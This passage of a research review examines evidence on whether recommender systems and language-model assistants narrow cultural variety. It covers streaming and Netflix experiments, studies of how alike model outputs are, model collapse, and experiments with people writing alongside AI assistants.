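Each of these simulations starts with a fixed set of possible categories, so none can show that categories stop changing. Barlacchi and colleagues could find that shoppers concentrate on coffee, but no new product category could appear in their simulation, with or without a recommender. Mansoury and colleagues divide a film with several genres equally among those genres, all from a fixed list of 18, so even a very successful mixture could not become a nineteenth genre. A test of that claim would have to let creators add new features and let people invent, merge and abandon labels, then compare how often they did so with and without recommendations.

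The simulations also provide little evidence about the other parts of the lock-in claim. None compares hybrids with otherwise similar specialists, so they do not measure a spanning penalty. Testing irreversibility would require removing the recommender after variety had fallen and checking whether variety recovered. The closest result comes from Chaney and colleagues' simulation in which the recommender was trained only once, after which overlap returned to the ideal level. But their simulated people had fixed tastes, so they could not have acquired a preference that kept them choosing the same things.

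## Studies of recommenders in use

In the simulations, researchers supplied a list of categories that nobody could add to. Real platforms keep several lists at once and revise them, and outsiders can see only some of these lists.

### The categories platforms use

In *Inequity by Design*, Campos Valverde describes how a song gets its tags on the way to a streaming service. The artist, record label or distributor tags it first. Those tags must fit a coding standard overseen by Digital Data Exchange, a non-profit that the music industry funds. The service's editors and data scientists then add more. Songs that people upload themselves may keep whatever tags they came with.

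The standard's genre list names 58 subgenres of rock, 19 of Latin music and five of reggae. It grew out of a list used by a major record label. A representative of Digital Data Exchange told Campos Valverde that music that earns little gets less attention in the list. A mixture of two rock styles is therefore more likely to have its own name than a mixture of two reggae styles.

Spotify has a much longer list, with more than 6,000 genres in March 2023. Software groups songs by their sound and their listeners, and analysts name the groups. In 2021 the name "bubblegrunge" appeared in the year-end summaries that Spotify gives its users. A few music critics had used the word dismissively in the 1990s, and Spotify applied it to a new generation of musicians. One user's bubblegrunge playlist had about 3,000 followers. This doesn't fit well with the claim that recommenders stop categories from changing,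 although a label with a playlist is far from an established genre.

Spotify also promotes some playlists as ignoring genre, telling advertisers that playlists such as Lorem "put quality first and genres last". In *“Genrefluid” Spotify Playlists and Mediations of Genre and Identity in Music Streaming*, Muchitsch (2023) looked up the genre tags of the 163 artists on Lorem on one day in November 2021. The artists had 341 tags between them, from 88 genres, and the ten most common genres covered 92% of the artists. Lorem does mix genres, but Spotify still sorts its artists into genres that listeners cannot see in the app.

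Other platforms combine fixed menus with looser labels. Apple Music first filed Lil Nas X's debut EP under country and later moved it to alternative, according to Quartz's *The problem with how the music streaming industry handles data*. On Wattpad, a site where people post and read stories, authors choose a genre from a menu and can add any tags. An author can therefore describe a mixed-genre story exactly, but an unusual tag brings few readers. One author's tag, "uselesslesbian", appeared on only six other stories. The site also has menus for readers, such as "Diverse Lit", that authors cannot choose as a genre. Its software places stories in these menus based on their tags.

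Much less is known about how these labels affect ranking. Campos Valverde found that it is still unclear which taxonomies the music services use. In a review for the British government, *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production*, Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues (2023) found very little public research on how music recommenders in use are designed and how they work.

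Genre can influence a ranking even if the system never reads a genre tag. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) describes an embedding that Spotify trained on more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users. The embedding places songs close together if they often appear on the same playlists. Many people make playlists by genre, so songs of the same genre form clusters. But Spotify retrained the embedding every day, so a country-trap song could move as listeners added it to different kinds of playlists.

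### Early evidence from Spotify and online retail

Anderson and colleagues used this embedding to measure how varied people's listening was. Their data covered more than 100 million users and about 70 billion plays during 28 days of July 2019. For each listener, they averaged the positions of all the songs played, then calculated each song's cosine similarity to that average. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when the directions match. A lower average similarity means more varied listening.

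In the toy embedding, a listener who plays only pure country scores 1, and one who splits plays equally between pure country and pure rap scores 0.71. A listener who plays only country rap also scores 1, because the vectors for those songs all point in the same direction. The score reflects how varied someone's listening is, not whether they like hybrids. If a recommender introduced a fan of country and rap to country rap, and the fan then played little else, their listening would score as less diverse.

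Anderson and colleagues compared the songs that Spotify listeners chose themselves, by searching or opening their own collections, with the songs that Spotify chose for them. For the vast majority of listeners, the songs Spotify chose were less varied. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 had also shifted toward choosing for themselves.

This doesn't show that recommendations narrowed anyone's taste. People may start a radio station when they want more of the same and search when they want something different. A station built around one song should play similar songs. The plays that Spotify chose also included playlists compiled by human editors, so algorithms did not cause the whole difference. People may also listen more widely than they did before streaming. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Datta and others that followed listeners over time and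 found that using streaming services increased the variety of what they played.

They also found a possible commercial reason for Spotify to avoid narrowing what people listen to. Among people who played similar numbers of songs, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service. But this may be because keen music lovers are more likely both to explore and to stay.

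A randomized experiment can rule out such differences between people. In spring 2019, Spotify ran one on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, each saw a shelf of ten suggested podcasts. The control group got the most popular shows among people of the same age group, gender and country. The treatment group got shows that a neural network picked using their music history and demographic data.

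Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* that personalization raised podcast streams per user by 29%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, it lowered individual diversity, measured by the entropy of podcast categories, by about 11.5%. The estimated fall was almost the same, 11.3%, among people who would have streamed a podcast whether or not their recommendations were personalized, which suggests that little of it came from the new listeners personalization drew in.

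Listeners' category mixes also became about 6% less alike by the researchers' measure. This form of collective diversity can rise without any change in what the population plays overall. Suppose Ana and Ben both play half country and half rap, and then Ana switches to only country and Ben to only rap. Their mixes no longer overlap, but country and rap still each get half of the plays.

Lee and Hosanagar found nearly the reverse in a randomized retail experiment published in 2019. Holtz and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher but lowered the overall diversity of sales. They suggest that the difference could come from the algorithm, the setting or the measure of diversity. In Barlacchi and colleagues' long-run simulations, the size of the effects also depended on both the recommender and the market.

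The effects on podcast listening shrank quickly after the experiment ended. This is evidence against the fear that a recommender permanently changes tastes, though two weeks is a short exposure. The experiment provides little evidence about feedback loops, because Spotify calculated all the suggestions in advance and did not update them. The shelf also disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast. The system therefore could not narrow its suggestions in response to what people did.

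### Netflix in 2025

Hesmondhalgh and colleagues noted in 2023 that large public experiments with real users were rare. A much larger one has since come from Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80% of viewing. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for the control group. The treatment group received every improvement engineers released during the period, such as new training methods and new ways of weighting a play against a thumbs-up.

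The researchers divided titles by popularity into the top 5%, the middle 45% and the bottom 50%. The improvements moved recommendations, and then viewing, from the top group to the middle, with little change for the bottom half. Concentration, measured as 1 minus Simpson's index, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Individual subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles.

People seem to have wanted the less popular titles they were offered. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the number of titles that people watched for at least half an hour, or to the end if shorter, rose by 1.3%. None of the changes aimed to promote titles of middling popularity. Aridor and colleagues' explanation for the shift is that a recommender tends to suggest a hit when it has too little data to predict whether someone would like a less popular title. A better algorithm can identify a good match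 from fewer plays. This helps titles in the middle most, because hits already reach their audiences and the most obscure titles still have too few plays for accurate predictions.

The three experiments had different comparison groups, which probably explains some of the disagreement between them:

| Experiment | Comparison | Individual diversity | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, retail | no recommender | unchanged or higher | lower |
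| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | lists of popular shows | lower | higher, in that listeners differed more |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | a slightly older recommender | slightly higher | higher |

A personalized system is likely to look diverse compared with a list of hits, but it may look less diverse compared with people finding things for themselves. The Netflix experiment did not test the second comparison, because both of its groups had a sophisticated recommender.

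In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues estimated the effects of larger changes to Netflix's recommender. They fitted a model to the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles, then recalculated those choices under other recommenders. A list based on popularity would cut engagement by 12%, and matrix factorization, the method Netflix used ten years earlier, would cut it by 4%. Both would also make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity.

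These estimates suggest that findings about older recommenders, including matrix factorization in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, may overstate how much current recommenders narrow viewing. But the model uses people's current tastes, after years of recommendations, so it can't show what they would have come to like without recommendations. The researchers on both studies worked for Netflix, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

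Neither study reports results by genre or for titles that span genres. If Aridor and colleagues' explanation is right, better algorithms should help a genre hybrid that already has a moderate audience but do little for an obscure one. Any disadvantage for hybrids would then come from their obscurity, and an equally obscure Western would share it.

### One boosted video

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms offers evidence on whether a recommender can overlook something its users would like, which the Netflix experiment did not test. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign from spring 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. It stopped the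 boost for each user after one reminder appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by about 15% that week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The mix of videos in people's feeds also changed, and the change lasted after the boost ended:

| Category | Share of recommendations, control group | Relative change in the next eight weeks |
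|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +0.6% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.0% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.8% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% |

These shifts are small; the share for games, for example, rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%. But the shifts are averages over everyone assigned to the campaign, and only 18% of that group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole change, the effect was about six times as large among people who saw a reminder because of the boost.

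Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Ordinary use could not correct this error, just as it could not correct the hidden hybrid's underestimated click rate. The boost produced new responses, and the system then changed its recommendations. If they are right, the trap occurred on a platform with more than 400 million daily users.

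The category figures only partly support this explanation. Celebrity entertainment gained much less than games or anime, which is surprising if the system had detected a taste for celebrities. Luo and colleagues point out that categories gained more if they had often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans before the experiment. But late-night use also stayed higher for the whole eight weeks. If people watch more gaming videos and fewer car videos at night, the extra late-night use alone could have changed the mix without the system learning anything new about their tastes.

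On either explanation, a brief change in exposure affected feeds for weeks. In the podcast experiment, where the system did not learn, the effects faded quickly. The contrast suggests that a recommender that learns from past behavior can preserve a pattern people would otherwise drop. It also suggests that a platform can dislodge an established pattern with little effort, which counts against the claim that such patterns are hard to reverse. The effect on total use of the app disappeared after about six weeks.

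### What musicians release

Recommenders can also change what creators make. In *Playing to the Algorithm* (2025), the economist Max Schnidman modeled listeners, Spotify's recommender and record labels. He fitted the model to Spotify listening sessions from summer 2018 and to the 9,244 songs that entered the American top 200 between 2017 and 2021. He then calculated which songs labels would have released if Spotify had recommended songs at random.

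Schnidman estimates that under random recommendations, songs would vary more in length and be 33 seconds longer on average, a substantial difference given that the average song in the top 200 lasted 3 minutes 23 seconds. In these estimates, listeners are more likely to play longer songs, but the recommender favours shorter ones and labels respond by making shorter songs. However, under random recommendations labels would also release fewer songs, and the value that listeners get from the service would fall by 4%.

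Under a recommender based only on popularity, songs would be 12 seconds shorter than they are now, and the value to listeners would fall by 13%. A ban on personalization could leave people worse off if bestseller lists took its place, as in Zielnicki and colleagues' estimates for Netflix.

Schnidman also found that the arrival of streaming and recommenders coincided with a 40-second fall in the length of songs on Billboard's Hot 100. This is weaker evidence that recommenders shortened songs, because streaming also changed how musicians earn money. Spotify pays for any play longer than 30 seconds, so two short songs earn more than one long song, which would have given labels a reason to shorten songs even without recommenders.

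The model describes songs by features such as length, tempo and danceability, but not by genre. It therefore can't show whether musicians make fewer hybrids, since a country-trap song could be as short as a song in a single genre. It also can't show whether musicians converge on one genre or split between several, as the creators in Jagadeesan and colleagues' theory do under different costs.

Charts and catalogues don't show a general fall in variety either. In Leek's figures, hit songs became less alike. Aridor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Benner and Waldfogel, who found that digitization has helped sustain production of medium-budget films. They also cite Lüke's 2025 study of German bookselling, in which moderately popular books made up a larger share online than in physical shops. Recommenders may have contributed to this, but online shops also have room for far more books.

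### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests whether a working recommender shows category-spanning items less often than specialist items of equal quality, though the existing experiments come close. Testing the claim that misfit work ranks lower requires that comparison.

The podcast experiment came closest. Each podcast had one or more of 13 category tags, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among them. Someone who played a single episode of a show tagged comedy, educational, family and stories therefore had an effective number of categories of 4, while someone who played a single episode of a show with one tag had 1. Personalization could have caused part of the fall in individual diversity by leading people to shows with fewer tags. Holtz and colleagues say they could not tell how much this contributed. If it contributed a lot, their result is partly evidence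 that the recommender favoured specialists over hybrids. Spotify could check by counting the tags on the shows it suggested to each group, though this would not take quality into account.

A platform could settle the question with a larger experiment. It would ask listeners how strongly new songs belong to each genre, then select 1,000 hybrids and 1,000 specialists. It would show each song to 1,000 randomly chosen users, enough to estimate its click rate about as precisely as in the earlier example of a single hybrid. Researchers would then pair hybrids with specialists that did equally well and count how often the ordinary recommender showed each song over the next six months. The trial would need two million showings, no more than the Chinese video platform serves to 5,000 average users in a day.

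The platform would have to keep the trial's clicks out of the recommender's training data. Otherwise those clicks would give the recommender the evidence that a hidden hybrid lacks, and could remove the disadvantage the trial was meant to measure. Researchers should also record who clicked on each song. A specialist's fans may all have similar listening histories, while a hybrid's fans are scattered among country and rap listeners and are harder to find. If the recommender showed hybrids less often, these records would help to explain why. To test the effect of labels, the platform could randomly list some hybrids as country, some as rap and some as both.

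Outsiders could try a cheaper test modelled on a study of Spotify's New Music Friday playlists. As Schnidman describes it, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021) compared the positions that curators gave songs with how well the songs did afterwards. Curators ranked songs by women and songs from independent labels higher than their later success would justify, which suggests that the curators favoured them. If hybrids did better than specialists that started at the same position, that would suggest the ranking undervalued hybrids. But the test could cover only songs that reached a playlist, so it would miss any hybrids that the platform never showed.

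## Measurements of how similar language model outputs are

A recommender ranks existing works, whereas an assistant writes new ones. If a million people ask assistants for a song lyric and get much the same answer, variety could fall before a recommender ranks anything. Researchers test for this by giving models open prompts, which have many good answers, and measuring how much the models' responses differ.

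### Cosine similarity

Researchers usually collect many answers to one prompt, use a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, and compute the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. Cosine similarity is the toy recommender's match score divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it depends only on their directions.

Suppose three answers to a prompt have the invented vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0), each of length 5. The similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.96 for the first and second answers, 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6 for the first and third, and 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 for the second and third. The similarity of the answers to that prompt is the average of the three pairs, 0.79.

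It is hard to say whether 0.79 is high, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and often a format, all of which raise the score even if the ideas are different.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Most recent work on this question responds to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, including a request for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, though the researchers excluded the least likely tokens.

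Among the 25 models the paper covers in detail, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to advertise phone cases. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto word for word.

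In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this test with 15 mostly newer models. They also reanalysed 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. A language model read each answer and recorded what it compared time to:

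| Time compared to | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| The second most common choice | 18.4% (a sculptor) | 4.5% (a thief) |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The percentages for the new answers add up to more than 100 because some answers contained several metaphors. Both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two main clusters. The two-dimensional plot had obscured this pattern. In the repeat of the test, such plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the answers.

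With this correction, the answers look even more alike to someone who asks only once. Among the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Most of the less common metaphors came from answers that listed several options, and five of the 15 models wrote most of those lists. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the less common metaphors still matter because a different request can elicit them, and they found that rewording the prompt did raise measured diversity. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced the least variety within each model.

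### What to compare the answers with

The only reference point in *Artificial Hivemind* was pairs of answers to different requests, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. The paper's current text describes this as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. A blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen have almost nothing in common, so any two sensible answers to the same question would score above 0.1. Comparing a score of 0.8 with 0.1 therefore makes it look more alarming than it should.

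Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering method decided which ideas were different. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method intended to increase variety, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Answering the same question therefore explains some of the measured similarity, but not all of it.

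The original study also pooled the 25 models' answers to each request, took the 50 most similar, and found that they came from about eight models on average. If each model answered distinctively, all 50 could come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, the 50 would amount to a random sample, which Schaeffer and colleagues calculate would come from about 22 models. The observed average falls between these two figures, but nobody knows what it would be for 25 human writers.

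The whole dispute lacks data on how often people would give the same answers as the models. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Models that choose it are reproducing a human habit if 80% of people would also choose it, but they have narrowed what people write if only 20% would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure this by paying people online to answer three of the prompts, but they did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

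### Comparisons with people

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three volunteer-written answers from an existing collection. They generated 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
| two different models | 0.750 |
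| two different people | 0.657 |

The fair comparison is between different models and different people, because no single person answered the same question 50 times. Different models gave more similar answers than different people did in 12 of the 13 languages, while in Basque people's answers were more similar. Low similarity was not always good, because the smallest models sometimes wrote gibberish in languages other than English, and this counted as variety. The gap between a model and people tended to be larger in languages the model translated well, so more capable models may not solve the problem.

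The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. To check this, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and also measured overlap by counting shared four-character sequences instead of using embeddings. Answers from one model were still more alike than answers from different people. But Davey and colleagues reported these checks only for answers from the same model, so length might explain part of the difference between 0.750 and 0.657.

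Length does not affect comparisons of one-word answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models each of 96 prompts eight times, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80% of the answers were the same word.

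For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with those of American students who listed members of each category in a study around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. Among trees, for example, only 31% of the students named oak first. Among fruits, 14% of the students named orange first, while it made up 3 of the models' 828 answers. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named their own country, the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

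The two groups had slightly different tasks, because the students were writing lists. Wording also affects the answers a great deal. "Diamond" made up 30% of the models' answers to "name a gemstone" but 88% when the request was for "a precious stone", the wording the students had seen. Parikh used the students' wording where it differed in this way, and the contrast between the groups is large enough that it would remain even with a good deal of error. The census and the multilingual study have different weaknesses but reach the same result, so current models are probably more alike than people.

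In the census, the models' most common answer was also the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. When asked for a vegetable, they answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" only 4 times out of 828, though "potato" is the more common word. Many of the most common answers seem to be what psychologists call prototypes, or highly typical members of a category, as a robin is for birds. A preference for typical members would matter for hybrids, which are atypical of every category they belong to, but one-word answers can't show how models treat them.

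### Whether models are becoming more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of ordinary objects, such as a shoe. They measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between models that different companies released around the same time.

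On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the real requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The decline did not depend on which models represented each company. But each model answered each prompt only once, and Patel and colleagues compared whole lists of uses as single texts. If newer models lay out their lists more similarly, the distance could shrink even if the uses are as varied as before. Patel and colleagues also did not compare the models' answers with people's.

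Other evidence that models are becoming more alike is mixed. In Parikh's census, later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than earlier ones, but some of the latest Claude models gave less conventional ones. Across the six largest model families, Parikh could no longer statistically detect the trend after separating small models from flagships. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within their models, about the same as in the original study. The claim that models are becoming more alike is therefore much less certain than the claim that they are alike.

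### Where the sameness comes from

Many researchers attribute the similarity of outputs to post-training on human preferences, and there is a plausible mechanism. A common form of this training would ideally multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The score r predicts how much raters will like the answer, and β limits how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose two good metaphors start out equally likely, raters slightly prefer one, its score is 0.3 higher, and β is 0.1. The preferred metaphor becomes e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as the other, or about 95% to 5%.

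Some experiments support this account. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and others, who found that preference training reduced the diversity of outputs. But newer work on models whose developers publish a copy after each stage finds that most of the convergence comes earlier. The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. Parikh measured how often each copy gave the answer that was most common among the 105 models:

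| Model | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Part of the first jump comes from the model learning to answer questions, since a base model (one without post-training) only continues text. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities that base models gave to the roughly six most popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share. It seems to make models more consistently give the answers they already ranked highly.

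Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this idea by controlling the fine-tuning data. They trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned time or the four other topics to be tested. The model still favoured one metaphor for most of these topics, including the river for time. They then added one example per topic. When the example used the metaphor the model already favoured, that metaphor rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, but when it used the sixth most common metaphor, that one reached only 1% to 12%. An example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect.

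Base models also showed the same behaviour without further training. When the prompt simply began a metaphor about time, Llama completed it in many ways, including comparisons to a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of Llama's completions were about a river. For two other base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, the most common comparison was to a thief, in 85% and 76% of completions respectively. Each model therefore produced mostly one metaphor, but that metaphor was not the same for all three. A shared tendency to sound like an assistant can explain repetition within a model better than similarity between models.

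Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results partly contradict this, because fine-tuning did introduce convergence on the sandwich when they repeated the example five to seven times. In Parikh's tests, the OLMo 3.1 base model never picked the word "serendipity" in 199 tries, but it picked it 14% of the time after fine-tuning.

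Later training can also make a model's answers more varied. DeepSeek built two of its models, V3-0324 and V3.2, from the same base. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in seven. This makes it doubtful that convergence is an inevitable result of learning to predict text. How a model is run also affects its answers, since 22 of 25 models with an optional reasoning mode gave more conventional answers with reasoning on.

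### Training on text that models wrote

A separate fear is that each generation of models will train on the last one's output and produce less varied text. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in 2023 and found that rare content disappears first. A version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

Sampling alone can cause the loss. Suppose a metaphor appears in 1% of the texts a model writes, and the next model learns only from 100 of those texts. The chance that none of them contains the metaphor is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example to learn from, and neither do its successors.

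The example assumes that generated text replaces the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that developers can keep the human data and add generated data to it, and found that this avoided the collapse. In the example, the 1% of human texts with the metaphor would then remain in the training data for every later model. Hardt's model of retraining similarly implies that a steady supply of human text keeps pulling a language model back toward human writing.

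Collapse of the original kind is therefore avoidable, but training on generated text could still make models more alike. If several companies train on the output of the same popular model, their models may all pick up its habits. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason rival models share phrases, but they did not test it. DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on the output of another of its own models, yet in the census V3-0324's answers were only about as conventional as those of the average Chinese model, which is weak evidence against a dramatic effect. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without that data.

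### Pictures passed back and forth

Repeated use can narrow models' output even without retraining. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. One drew a picture from a description, the other described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from that description. The researchers ran 100 varied opening prompts at seven temperatures, for 100 rounds each.

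One run began with a prime minister studying papers about a fragile peace deal, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The endings of all 700 runs fell into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. The researchers called the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made each step more variable but did not prevent the drift. Other pairs of models also ended in clusters of similar images.

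The count of 12 groups is not very reliable. When the researchers analysed each temperature separately, the same method usually found 15 to 20 groups, although each analysis covered only a seventh of the runs. Some groups are also broad, such as one that contains both landscapes and animals. Hintze and colleagues point out that stories also drift toward the familiar when people retell them from memory in a chain. They argue that the AI loops lose more diversity, but this study too lacks a human baseline, because they did not have people draw and describe the same scenes.

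According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, some longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds settled on one stock scene, then suddenly switched to another several hundred rounds later. Hintze attributes the drift toward such scenes largely to the training images, which reflect what people like to photograph.

### Similar answers and preserved categories

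In *‘Visual elevator music’*, the computer scientist Elgammal (2026) concludes from this experiment that cultural stagnation is "already happening". He grants that most people never use AI in such a loop, but uses it to find out what the systems preserve when nobody intervenes. The experiment is reasonable for that purpose, but it can't support his conclusion because it left out the people in a culture who get bored with lighthouses and draw something else.

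The text experiments have a similar limit because they compare answers to the same request. Two songwriters who ask for help with different songs and describe them in detail may get quite different lyrics from the same model, and may then rewrite them. High similarity between answers to one prompt therefore doesn't establish how similar finished works will be.

Even if the finished works did become more alike, the categories could still change. If a model answers "oak" every time it is asked to name a tree, researchers learn which example it gives most often, but not how it separates trees from shrubs. To study how categories change, they could ask successive generations of models to describe the same country-trap songs as the genre emerges, and record when the models start using the new name and whether they still classify the songs as rap. Parikh repeated 31 of the census prompts after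 about three months and found no more change than chance would produce, but he used the same models, so stable answers were to be expected.

Models can also converge on something unusual. When Parikh prompted 44 models for "an unusual fruit", the answers included 12 fruits, but 44% were durian and 34% were rambutan. A request for a song that breaks the rules of genre might likewise produce country rap nearly every time. The songs would then have little variety, but they would not preserve the old genres. This would resemble the equilibrium in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model where every creator makes the same mixture.

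## Experiments with people who write with AI assistants

Researchers test whether similar model outputs lead to similar finished works by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning some people an assistant. Raters score each work without knowing who had an assistant, and software measures how alike the works in each group are, usually by comparing embeddings.

Each work can improve while collective diversity falls, because diversity depends on how much the works differ from one another. If ten writers each replace a different weak plot with the same good one, all ten stories improve, but they now share a single plot.

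### Better stories that were more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Of the people who could ask for an idea, 88% did. Then 600 evaluators rated six stories each.

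| Change relative to writers without AI | One AI idea on offer | Up to five on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating (fit with the audience, promise as a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group's stories, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The ratings rose mainly for people who had scored low on a word test of creativity. The most creative writers gained almost nothing.

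Both increases in similarity were less than one point, but the unassisted stories' similarity scores covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 11% and 9% of that range. These figures don't measure how many distinct plots disappeared. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while the range of stories available to everyone narrows. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, they and their colleagues saw the same pattern in humorous caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

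### Where the sameness enters

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 people with experience in writing or copyediting to write 300 essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. The writers did a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model GPT-3 and a third with InstructGPT, a version post-trained with human feedback. Padmakumar and He recorded every keystroke so they could separate a writer's own words from the model's. Each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays it helped with.

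Padmakumar and He compared the essays' content by reducing each essay to its key points and measuring how much the wording overlapped between essays on the same topic. The overlap was 0.154 for solo essays, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT, and only InstructGPT's increase was statistically significant. By one of their cut-offs for treating two points as the same, 94% of the key points were unique in solo essays, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT.

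The text that writers typed themselves stayed as varied as before. The extra similarity came from the sentences InstructGPT supplied, and there was no sign that people had begun to think alike during a session. The contrast between the two models supports the view that post-training narrows output. But InstructGPT had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

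### Indian and American writers

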